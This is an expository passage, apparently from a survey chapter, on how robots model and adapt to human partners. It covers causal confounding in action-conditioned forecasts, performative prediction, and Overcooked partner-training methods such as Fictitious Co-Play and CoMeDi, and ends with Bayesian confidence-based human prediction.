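A robot that cannot hear decides to reach left for its own reasons, so its choice says nothing about what the person asked for. The correct forecast uses the plain frequency of each request:

$$P\big(\text{right} \mid do(\text{arm left})\big) = \sum_c P(\text{right} \mid \text{arm left}, c)\,P(c) = 0.9\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 0.5 = 0.5$$

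The $do$ marks an action that the planner sets, regardless of what made the recorded partner act. The planner predicts a clash in 18% of leftward reaches, but clashes occur in 50%. In this example the arm has no influence on people, yet the model has learned that reaching left makes them go right. Tests on held-out recordings would not reveal the mistake, because there people do go right in 82% of cases when their partner reaches left.

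INTERACT could make this error because it receives only a second of joint and gripper positions, not speech, gaze or object locations. Kedia and colleagues note that their framework could use visual cues. If the model in the example also received the person's words, it would forecast 90% after one request and 10% after the other, and both forecasts would still be correct for a robot that makes its own choices.

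Timing can mislead a model in the same way. In the cart task, whoever moves first makes the other wait. If the arm has reached the cart by the end of the recorded second, the person was probably holding back when it set off. A model conditioned on the arm's final position can therefore learn that people wait whenever the arm moves forward. A planner that relies on this might send the arm forward just as the person starts to move. When a robot's action is a true intervention, what the person does in the first half-second cannot depend on where the robot goes in the next. Tang and colleagues propose a test for this property. INTERACT's design does not enforce it, because the partner's final pose affects all 15 steps of the forecast.

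A simpler remedy is to make better recordings, in which the operator tosses a coin to decide which object the arm reaches for. The choice would then no longer depend on what the person had said. The operator would still have to be ready to stop the arm for safety, and those stops would depend on the person, but most of the false influence would disappear.

### Testing an action-conditioned forecast with people

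Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, tested an action-conditioned model during live interaction. It uses no large dataset. The robot first infers from the person's movements $o$ which goal $g$ they would pursue if left alone. It then forecasts the goal $g'$ that they will settle on once the robot pursues its own goal $g_R$:

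$$P(g' \mid o, g_R) = \sum_{g} P(g' \mid g, o, g_R)\,P(g \mid o)$$

The last factor does not contain $g_R$. The robot therefore cannot mistake its own plan for evidence of what the person wanted in the first place, which is what went wrong in the example with the spoken requests. The formula has the right structure for an intervention, but its accuracy depends on the factor that describes the person's response, and Pandya and colleagues wrote that rule by hand:

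$$P(g' \mid g, o, g_R) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta\big[\,w_1\lVert x_H - g'\rVert - w_2\lVert g' - g_R\rVert + w_3\lVert g' - g\rVert\,\big]\Big)$$

where $x_H$ is the person's position. The rule favours goals that are near the person, far from the robot's goal and close to what the person already had in mind. In simulation the weights were 2, 0.9 and 2. Suppose that two objects lie a metre apart, that the person stands a metre from each and wants the first, and that $\beta$ is 1. The rule gives a 95% chance that the person takes the first object if the robot goes for the second, and 75% if the robot goes for the first as well.

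The robot uses the forecast in two ways. If the person seems sure of their goal, the robot picks a goal for itself that probably won't make them change theirs. If the person seems undecided, the robot tries to steer them towards the division of goals with the shortest total distance.

In the live study, 21 people moved an avatar on a screen with their hand and collected diamonds alongside a virtual robot. Each person played four 45-second games with each of three robots, in random order. The naive robot always went for the diamond nearest to it. The reactive robot inferred the person's goal and took the nearest of the other diamonds. The proactive robot used the action-conditioned model.

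| | Naive | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Hesitation before reaching (seconds) | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| "I often changed" my first pick because of the robot (1–5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Share who ranked it first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The proactive robot clearly beat the reactive one, which shows that it can help to forecast the effect of the robot's choice instead of just watching the person. But the two robots differed in more than their forecasts, so part of the difference may come from the proactive robot's attempts to steer undecided people.

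But the naive robot, which has no human model, collected the most. It committed at once, so people could see where it was going and pick something else. However, they reported changing their minds most often with this robot, and only four of the 21 liked it best. The task also suited it, because losing a second to change course on a screen matters little, whereas a person carrying a hot pan may not be able to make way.

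### What a theory of the person adds

Pandya and colleagues used a hand-written rule because they had too few recordings to train a network. Swamy and colleagues found in their driving simulation that the choice of model matters even with plenty of data. They compared goal-and-reward models with black-box networks, which learn to predict the person's actions without assuming that the person is pursuing a reward.

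In the simulation, the robot's car starts ahead of another car on a three-lane road. A program that drives the other car receives the robot's plan and picks its own best plan according to five considerations. The goal-and-reward model makes the same assumptions and has to learn only the weight of each consideration. The black-box network has three layers of 128 units and also receives the robot's plan, so both models are action-conditioned.

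The researchers trained the black-box network on three kinds of data. The first came from the driver reacting to another vehicle that followed various fixed paths. For the second, the robot drove using its current model, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on the resulting data. The third added data from a robot that already drove optimally. An engineer could not collect this data in practice because it requires perfect knowledge of the driver.

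With the first kind, the network could fail to improve no matter how much data it received. Repeated retraining did not seem to be enough either, and the network also needed examples of good driving. But the goal-and-reward model could learn from the first kind alone and needed less data. Making the forecast depend on the robot's action is therefore not enough if the data contain too few of the actions a good robot would take.

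One plausible reason is that the simulated car, like the shelf robot that never reaches right, collects no evidence about the actions it avoids. The goal-and-reward model can avoid this problem because keeping away from a passing car in one situation shows that a driver generally wants to keep away from cars.

This comparison favours the goal-and-reward model because the simulated driver was designed to behave as the model assumes. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver so that it no longer fit those assumptions, and the model still often led to good driving. They put this partly down to luck, because the model's wrong forecasts happened to combine well with a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. Its forecasts were not necessarily better than the network's.

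They had seen a more extreme case in an earlier version of the task, where the robot tried to get a driver ahead of it to move aside. Almost any forecast, right or wrong, predicted that the driver would leave the lane, and so led to the correct plan. They redesigned the task so that a wrong forecast of the driver's response would matter more.

The team also tested covariate shift by moving the trained models to a new interaction. The goal-and-reward model did better there too, even with a driver whose behaviour differed a lot from that in training. Of the results, this one matters most for a robot that will face situations unlike those in its recordings. But the driver was always a program, and the researchers chose how the theory would be wrong in every version. Real people may depart from the theory in ways the researchers didn't test.

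With enough data from the right situations, a network can do about as well as the hand-written rule. In Pandya and colleagues' simulations, a network trained on 3.5 million examples reached 7.7 goals per game, against 7.5 for the rule, with a spread of about 4 between games. Simulated people still changed their first goal in 17% of games with the network, and Pandya and colleagues suspect this figure would have been lower without distribution shift. They could not include the network in the live study because there was no large dataset of real people doing the task.

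### Gathering new data beside the robot

When recordings are outdated, engineers can make new ones with the current robot. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, does this for a policy that copies an expert. Engineers train a first policy on the expert's recordings and let it run. The expert then says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

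The guarantee compares the trained policies with the best single policy for all the data collected. If one policy fits all the data well, then after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies also does well in the situations it reaches itself. It is reasonable to hope for a good fit in DAgger's original setting, because the expert gives the same advice in a given situation no matter which policy led there.

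When the method is applied to a human model, nobody has to ask an expert how people would respond, because their responses can be observed. However, people can be observed responding only to the action the robot took, and they may respond differently once the robot is retrained. Suppose that in the first round people take the right-hand object after 90% of the arm's leftward reaches. The retrained robot moves more abruptly, and in the second round they do so after only 50%. If both rounds contain equally many leftward reaches, the pooled data give 70%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for either version of the robot.

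DAgger's guarantee still holds in this case, but it is weak because no single model fits both rounds. If engineers keep only the newest round, the forecast is right for the robot that made those recordings, but they lose half of the data. Retraining then changes the robot again, and people may respond differently again. Describing the robot's action in more detail would allow one model to fit both rounds if people are reacting to the abrupt movement itself, but not if they have lost trust in the robot.

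The recordings also need to include good robot behaviour. In imitation learning the expert demonstrates it from the start, but in collaboration nobody knows in advance how the best robot would act. Swamy and colleagues' retrained network shows what can happen without such examples. They suggest that recordings of two people might provide them in tasks where the best robot would behave much as a person does. INTERACT's training on pairs of people may also do this, although Kedia and colleagues chose it because such data were plentiful.

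Repeated retraining has had mixed results. In Patel and Chernova's household experiment, training on data from days when the robot had acted helped one of the two older methods and harmed the other. Engineers face the same problem when they update a cloned game partner or recalibrate a safety margin.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models whose predictions change what they predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of people's behaviour once a robot acts on the model $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on an observation $z$. Repeated retraining fits each model to the behaviour that the previous one produced:

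$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, so that it is the best fit to the behaviour it causes itself. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the behaviour which that other model would cause:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

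For example, let $\theta$ be the forecast share of people who take the right-hand object. Suppose the robot leaves that object free more often as $\theta$ rises, so that people take it with probability $0.4 + 0.4\,\theta$. If the first forecast is the 74% from the original recordings, successive rounds of retraining give 69.6%, 67.8% and 67.1%, and the forecast settles at two thirds. It is stable there because people take the object as often as the model predicts.

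The optimal forecast is 100%. The robot then always leaves the right-hand object free, and 80% of people take it. The forecast is overconfident, but it makes people more predictable, so its mean squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the stable forecast. Retraining never reaches the optimal forecast because each round treats people's current behaviour as fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

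$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that people's behaviour can move when the model changes by one unit. The constant $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error as a function of the model, so a larger $\gamma$ means that the data determine the best model more precisely. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so this bound guarantees convergence only if people's behaviour changes by less than the forecast does. In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, and each round removes 60% of the remaining distance.

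A robot that switches abruptly between actions breaks the condition. Suppose a moving arm draws people's attention, so they reach for the same object as the arm 70% of the time. The robot reaches left whenever it predicts that more than half of people will go right. If it predicts that 74% will go right, it always reaches left, and only 30% of people go right. After retraining, it predicts 30% and always reaches right, so 70% go right. The forecast then alternates between 30% and 70% with each retraining.

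The alternation would stop if the robot responded more smoothly, reaching left with a probability equal to the forecast. People would then go right with probability $0.7 - 0.4\,\theta$, and retraining would converge to a forecast of 50%. That forecast would be correct and stable, but the robot and the person would still clash in 70% of reaches, so convergence is a poor measure of how well they work together.

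An action-conditioned model would do better with the same recordings. Because the smooth robot reaches both ways at random, one round of recordings is enough to learn that people follow the arm 70% of the time in either direction. A planner could use that relation to calculate that the robot should wait until the person has chosen. The relation stays the same when the robot's policy changes, so the model does not need repeated retraining here. It would need it only where people's responses to the same action change.

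The theorem is of limited help with changes of that kind. It requires a curvature that neural forecasters generally lack. It also assumes that people's behaviour depends only on the model in use, not on their memory of earlier versions. Someone who has clashed with the arm for a month will probably stay wary of it after an update, and the first recordings made with the new version will include that wariness.

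## Can simulated partners prepare a robot for real people?

A robot can practise with a simulated person far more often than with real people, but it can come to depend on the simulation's mistakes.

### How a learning robot exploits a simulated person

Let $J(\pi, h)$ be the average score of robot policy $\pi$ with a partner who behaves according to $h$. Engineers want the policy with the highest $J(\pi, h)$ for real people, but reinforcement learning in simulation looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi, \hat h)$, where $\hat h$ is the simulated person's behaviour.

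Suppose a robot cook can reach the pot through a narrow gap in 6 steps or go round in 10. If the other cook blocks the gap, the robot needs 12 extra steps. The simulated cook steps aside 95% of the time, so the gap route takes $6 + 0.05 \times 12 = 6.6$ steps on average and the robot learns to use it. Real people step aside only 60% of the time, which raises the average to $6 + 0.4 \times 12 = 10.8$ steps. The gap route is therefore 3.4 steps shorter than going round in simulation, but 0.8 steps longer with real people. The simulated cook's inaccuracy would not affect a robot that always went round.

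Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors because it tries very many policies and keeps those that score well in simulation, including some that score well only because of an error in the simulation. If ten policies are equally good with real people, and the simulated score of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. More tests with the same simulated person would repeat the error, so researchers need a second model or live people to detect it.

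### Practice with one cloned cook

Carroll and colleagues used both in their 2019 Overcooked experiment, which asked whether an agent needs human data to work with people. Programs had beaten experts at Go and other competitive games after self-play, or practice with copies of themselves. An opponent's unexpected mistake helps the program in those games, but a partner's mistake hurts it in a cooperative game. In one of the paper's examples, an agent picks an option worth 8 points if its partner makes the best choice, but the partner makes the other choice and both get 1.

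The experiment used five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on a direction of travel. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them around it. Each soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and earns 20 points.

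The team discarded recordings of pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. For each kitchen, they split the remaining recordings in half and trained a separate cloned cook on each half. One clone served as the practice partner and the other stood in for a real person in tests, so an agent could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the clone it had practised with.

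The main comparison was between three agents. The first learned by self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that practised with one another, with copies of the best regularly replacing the worst. The third practised with the cloned cook. In most kitchens, this third agent had to start with self-play and switch to the clone gradually, because an agent paired with a competent clone from the start often let the clone do all the work.

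The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own partners but much worse with the test clone. They struggled to do even as well with it as the practice clone did. The third agent did clearly better, and came closer to an agent that had practised with the test clone itself. These results probably overstate how well the method would work with new people, because both clones learned from the same pool of players and were likely more like each other than like any new person.

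A planning program depended even more on an accurate model of its partner. It did well when given an exact model of the test clone. When it used the practice clone as its model, it often got stuck in loops with the test clone and delivered little or nothing. To keep planning feasible, the researchers had made all the cooks in this test take their most probable action every time, so no random move broke the loops.

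In the live test, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

These figures exclude 41 games. In many of them, people mainly tested the agent, for example by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). People meeting a household robot for the first time may well test it in the same way, so the analysis that includes these games is arguably closer to real use.

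The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that live players learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which mostly helped the self-play agents because their habits were the most rigid. In Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, these agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The clone was also a very poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The comparison with simulation is inexact because the team improved the agents' training settings after the live study and did not repeat the study.

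Practice with a clone might also help because a clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to more situations whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population agent should have had the same benefit and did badly. They did not rule it out, and later work makes it look more plausible.

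### A population of self-play cooks

Later methods give the agent many different practice partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no recordings of people. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 cooks by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Separate cooks tend to settle on different habits, such as which side to pass on.
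2. Save each cook before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners of varying skill.
3. Freeze these partners and train one new agent to score as well as possible with all of them.

The partners cannot change, so the new agent has to adapt to them. The saved beginners mattered a great deal. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with partners the agent had not practised with.

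| Partner in the test | Full method | Only fully trained partners | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play cooks | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained cooks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

In the live study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a co-trained population or with a cloned cook (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to the other three agents. The agent trained with a cloned cook beat the self-play agent, as Carroll and colleagues had found.

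Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stood still much of the time. Agents that practise only with skilled cooks rarely encounter this, but a simulated beginner saved before training may also stand still often. The agent also split its use of the two pots about as evenly as people did, with a difference of 11 percentage points compared with 14 for people. The other agents strongly favoured one pot.

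The clones had very little human data to learn from. The team recorded five games per kitchen and split the data evenly between the practice clone and a test clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many games. A better model of people might have narrowed the gap, so the study does not show that human data are unnecessary.

### Cooks who want something else

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play try to maximise the game's score, whereas people may also have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can cause a failure in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion soup is more efficient there, so every cook in the Fictitious Co-Play population learns to make only that. If a person starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with them adds an onion and spoils it.

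Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each practice partner a private reward

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \phi(s, a_1, a_2)^{\top} w$$

where $\phi$ records which events have just occurred, such as someone picking up a tomato, and $w$ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. The researchers draw $w$ at random. They then train the partner to maximise its private reward beside a teammate that maximises the game's score. Many of the resulting partners behave alike, so the researchers keep only those whose event counts differ most. They combine these with partners that play for the score, making 36 in total, and train the final agent with all of them.

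Yu and colleagues prove that for any person who follows a fixed policy, some hidden reward can account for their behaviour. This is a weak guarantee, because a reward of zero for every event makes all policies equally good and so accounts for any behaviour. The proof does not ensure that a random search over $w$ will find the preferences people have. The researchers also have to choose the list of events.

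In the live study, 60 volunteers were split between five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents, then tried to score as highly as possible. They clearly preferred the new agent in free play. When people played for points in a kitchen with many possible orders, it averaged 382.5, about 18% more than the best of three other population methods, which averaged 316.8 to 323.5. It collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the others mostly left unused. In two of the three kitchens that used only onions, the methods scored about the same.

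Yu and colleagues also compared Carroll and colleagues' cloned cooks with real players and found that the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range of games that people played. A single policy trained to predict all the players can easily miss distinct styles, and some preferences, such as one for tomatoes, may not appear in the recordings at all.

The difference between simulated and real partners matters for testing as well as training, because tests with a simulated partner can hide which agent works best with people. In Counter Circuit with a cloned partner, the new agent scored about 107, slightly less than the 109 to 111 of an earlier method that rewards variety among its practice partners. With live players, the new agent did significantly better than all the others.

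### Conventions that do not fit together

Partners can also differ in ways that don't affect whom they can work with. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work with the same teammates. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) instead look for conventions (shared ways of dividing the work) that are incompatible with each other. Each new convention should score well with its own partner and badly with partners from earlier conventions.

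This goal rewards a cook for sabotaging games with partners that follow another convention. A cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of a game and watch whether its partner picks it up. If the partner ignores the plate, the cook stops working because it knows that the partner follows another convention. The two conventions then look incompatible even if they divide the work in the same way. The team's algorithm, CoMeDi, discourages this by adding games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both conventions and then switch to the cook's own partner without warning. The cook can no longer tell from an ignored plate which convention its partner follows, so it does better to keep working.

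To train convention $\pi_n$, the algorithm minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha\,J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta\,J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that fits best with $\pi_n$, and $J_M$ is the score after the switch in the mixed games. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly training favours incompatibility and good faith. In a simple game where two players move along a beam, a player without mixed games stepped off the end in 16% of games with a partner from the other convention. With $\beta = 0.25$ or more this never happened. At $\beta = 1$, however, the new convention matched the old one perfectly in 24% of games, so too much good faith reduced the variety.

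The final agent practised with itself while also imitating eight conventions in the Overcooked kitchens. Twenty-five people recruited online played 40-second games with it and three other agents. Another eight people played in person with an expert human cook.

| Partner | Average score, Cramped Room | Average score, Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Partners with statistically different actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
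| CoMeDi without mixed games | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| Expert human | not given | 3.25 |

CoMeDi beat all the other agents in both kitchens, and in Coordination Ring it narrowly but significantly beat the expert (p = 0.045). The comparison with the expert is rough because different people took part. The live study also did not include Fictitious Co-Play or an agent trained with a clone.

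The CoMeDi agent may simply have been better at the cooking task. When paired with copies of themselves in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent delivered 5.36 soups on average and the self-play agent delivered 3.47. With people, CoMeDi scored 69% as much as it had with its copies and self-play scored 60%, so a large part of the gap between the two agents already existed without human partners.

People's habits varied less than the method might suggest. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 players mostly followed the convention the algorithm had found by ordinary self-play. Yet the self-play agent scored worst in that kitchen, so sharing most people's usual convention was not enough. No player followed a single convention perfectly, and Sarkar and colleagues think CoMeDi also coped better when people departed from their usual one. But the agent has no memory and sometimes broke a routine a person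 had settled into. In Cramped Room, agents sometimes stood holding an onion, waiting for the person to fetch a plate.

### Sampling new partners from recordings

Instead of a fixed list of partners, engineers can train a model that generates them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, do this with a method called GAMMA. One network, the encoder, reads a whole game and summarises the player's style as a short list of numbers $z$. A second, the decoder, uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

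$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)} \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded game, $\tau_{<t}$ is the part before step $t$, $q$ is the encoder and $p$ the decoder. The first term improves the predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from it should give a plausible player. The weight $\beta$ balances the two.

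The agent practises with a partner whose style is newly drawn for each game. A style drawn from between two recorded ones can produce a partner that isn't in the recordings. The recorded games can come from people, simulated cooks or both. A small set of human games can show which styles to sample more often, so that the agent meets fewer partners that behave unlike any human player.

Liang and colleagues report that live players did better with GAMMA agents than with agents trained directly on the same simulated populations, including those of Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. GAMMA also helped when the data came from people. Training on human data worked very well in their live study, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. Strouse and colleagues had found that agents did better without human data, but they trained their human clones on few recordings, which may partly explain the disagreement.

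GAMMA does not remove policy-induced shift. If the recordings come from pairs of people, the styles describe how players treat each other, so a style between a fast player's and a patient player's is still a guess about how someone would treat a robot. The style also stays fixed for the whole game, so GAMMA can simulate a player who loses trust in the agent mid-game only if the decoder has learned such changes from the recorded games.

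### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits?

All these methods vary the partner, which also varies the situations the agent sees. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents independently in each of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens and measured how much the score fell when an agent played with one of the others instead of a copy of itself. They then trained another ten agents in the same way, except that every practice game began from a situation saved during games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it could not learn another agent's conventions.

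| Kitchen | Usual training: with a copy | Usual training: with another agent | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with another agent | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 | no real gap |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 | no real gap |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 | 87% |
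| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 | 58% |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure comes from situations the agents had never met. For Coordination Ring, this conclusion depends on the measure. The gap between the agents' scores with copies of themselves and with other agents fell by only 40%, partly because their scores with copies also rose. But their average score with other agents more than doubled, and nearly reached the old agents' score with copies of themselves.

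The saved situations came from games between the same ten agents used in the later test. A robot would not have situations saved from its future users' games, so varied starts from simulated partners may help it less. The experiment also involved no people. It shows that unfamiliar situations cause much of the difficulty simulated cooks have working together, but people may differ from these agents in other ways.

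The result still changes how we should interpret earlier Overcooked scores. A high score shows that an agent can carry on from unusual situations, but is weaker evidence that it understands its partner. Fictitious Co-Play's untrained partners probably leave the kitchen in many odd states, which might explain why they helped so much. CoMeDi's mixed games likewise make an agent continue with its own partner from a situation it might not have reached alone. In both cases, the benefit may come partly from the situations rather than the partners' habits.

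Scores also depend heavily on how researchers implement a method. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of Fictitious Co-Play, it scored 161 with a clone in Coordination Ring and about 94 in Counter Circuit. Until then, no method had a published score above 107 in Coordination Ring or 56 in Counter Circuit.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which familiarity with many situations is not enough. In some, only one cook can see which soup to make and has to let the other know. Agents trained by self-play agree on private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter, that a stranger would not understand. In the simplest such kitchen, they scored 154 with their usual partner and −55 with another agent, because wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starts raised the score with another agent only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 46, but its agents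 scored just 64 with copies of themselves, and Gessler and colleagues note that their population was fairly small.

### Keeping simulated people realistic over a long game

Adding more partners does not stop a clone's small errors from compounding over a long game. Carroll and colleagues' rule that a stuck cook should move at random is a simple repair, and two more general ones exist.

The first is to let the simulated person learn by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour. For a single decision in situation $s$, the simulated person chooses action probabilities $p$ that maximise

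$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\hat h(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ is worth for the task, $\hat h$ is the clone, and the second term grows as $p$ moves away from the clone. The solution is

$$p(a) \propto \hat h(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose two cooks block each other. The clone steps aside 10% of the time and otherwise keeps pushing, although stepping aside is worth 3 points more. The simulated person steps aside 23% of the time with $\lambda = 3$, 69% with $\lambda = 1$, and 98% with $\lambda = 0.5$. A small $\lambda$ produces a partner that rarely gets stuck but may be more sensible than real people, while a large $\lambda$ preserves the clone's mistakes along with its human habits.

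The penalty depends on the clone's probabilities, so it is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. It also rules out any action to which the clone assigns zero probability, however useful that action would be. For example, simulated people can respond to a robot by stepping back and waiting only if the clone assigns that response some probability.

The second repair is to fine-tune the simulated person on games it has played itself. For example, a simulated cook might stray one square above the route that a recorded player took to the pot. The training program picks whichever of the model's high-probability moves brings the cook closest to the recorded player's next position, here a step down. It then trains the model to make that move from the off-route square. After many corrections, the simulated cook can recover from its own small errors. Engineers can also reward whole games that resemble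 recorded ones, for example in how often players use each pot or how long they stand still.

Returning the simulated cook to the recorded route works while the other partner behaves as in the recording. If a robot is standing on that route, the cook would move straight into it. The recording then no longer shows the right response, so further tuning could make the simulated person less realistic. Both repairs can keep a simulated person close to what people did beside their recorded partners, but only recordings made beside the robot can show how people respond to it. Carroll and colleagues recommended collecting such recordings from time to time and retraining the clone on them.

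Even a realistic simulated person can be a poor training partner, as Jiang and colleagues found in their handover simulations.

### From cooking games to robots

Carroll, Strouse, Yu, Sarkar, Liang and their colleagues all got their live results from people playing Overcooked on a screen. These results are good evidence that practice partners matter, but they do not show how much the same methods would improve a physical robot. A player in the game chooses among six actions and usually sees the whole kitchen, whereas a person taking a cup from a robot arm can lean, hesitate, tighten their grip or look away.

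A useful population of simulated people would probably be harder to create for a physical task such as handing over a cup than for Overcooked. Separate rounds of self-play can discover different routes around a kitchen, but the score doesn't reward a simulated arm for moving like a human one. An untrained partner in Overcooked wanders about harmlessly, whereas a simulated person who flails at random might teach a real robot to keep so far away that it never hands over the cup.

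Population methods also need a shared score. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the score does not match how people approach the task. A soup delivery counts the same for both cooks, but at home one user may want the dishes washed immediately and another may want quiet. Private rewards like those of Yu and colleagues could represent such differences if engineers knew which events to include. A language model can generate a user's reactions without such a list, as in Patel and Chernova's household simulation, but engineers would still need to check those reactions with real users.

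Varied starting situations seem the easiest of these ideas to transfer, because they don't require a model of what people want. A robot at the shelf could practise with the can already on its side, the pepper missing or its own arm halfway to the wrong object. This practice would help it recover from such situations, whoever caused them, but would not help it judge whether the person now expects it to pick up the can.

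## How can a robot adapt to a person who is adapting to it?

A human model built from recordings or simulated partners will sometimes be wrong about the person beside the robot. At a minimum, the robot can detect these errors and act more cautiously. Learning how the person actually behaves takes more data, and the person may have changed again by the time the robot has learned it.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

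In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use a single number, $\beta$, to represent confidence in a model of human behaviour. As in Liu and colleagues' goal inference, the probability $P(a_H \mid s, \beta)$ that a person takes action $a_H$ in situation $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a_H))$, where $Q$ is the action's value to someone with the assumed goal. In goal inference, $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose well, whereas here it describes how far the robot should trust the model. For example, someone walking in a direction that seems pointless may be avoiding a coffee spill that the robot has not detected. The person is acting sensibly, but the model predicts them badly, and a lower $\beta$ makes its forecast less certain.

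The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of several values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after every action it observes:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(a_H \mid s, \beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(a_H \mid s, \beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

Suppose that a person can choose between two actions worth 1 and 0 to them, and that the robot considers $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 0$ equally likely. The person takes the better action with probability 0.95 if $\beta$ is 3 and 0.5 if it is 0, so the forecast is 0.73. Then the person takes the worse action. The probability that $\beta$ is 3 falls from 0.5 to

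$$\frac{0.047 \times 0.5}{0.047 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.09$$

and the forecast that the person will take the better action next time falls to 0.54, little better than a coin toss.

Caution after a surprise can waste time. Suppose the robot saves 2 seconds by reaching at once if the person takes the better action, and loses 4 seconds if they don't. Reaching saves time on average only if the forecast probability of the better action is above two thirds, so the robot reaches when the forecast is 0.73 and waits when it is 0.54. It then needs to see three expected actions in a row before the forecast passes two thirds again. If the surprise was a slip by someone who otherwise takes the better action 95% of the time, waiting for those three turns loses about 5 seconds. If the person has become unpredictable, waiting saves an average of one second per turn.

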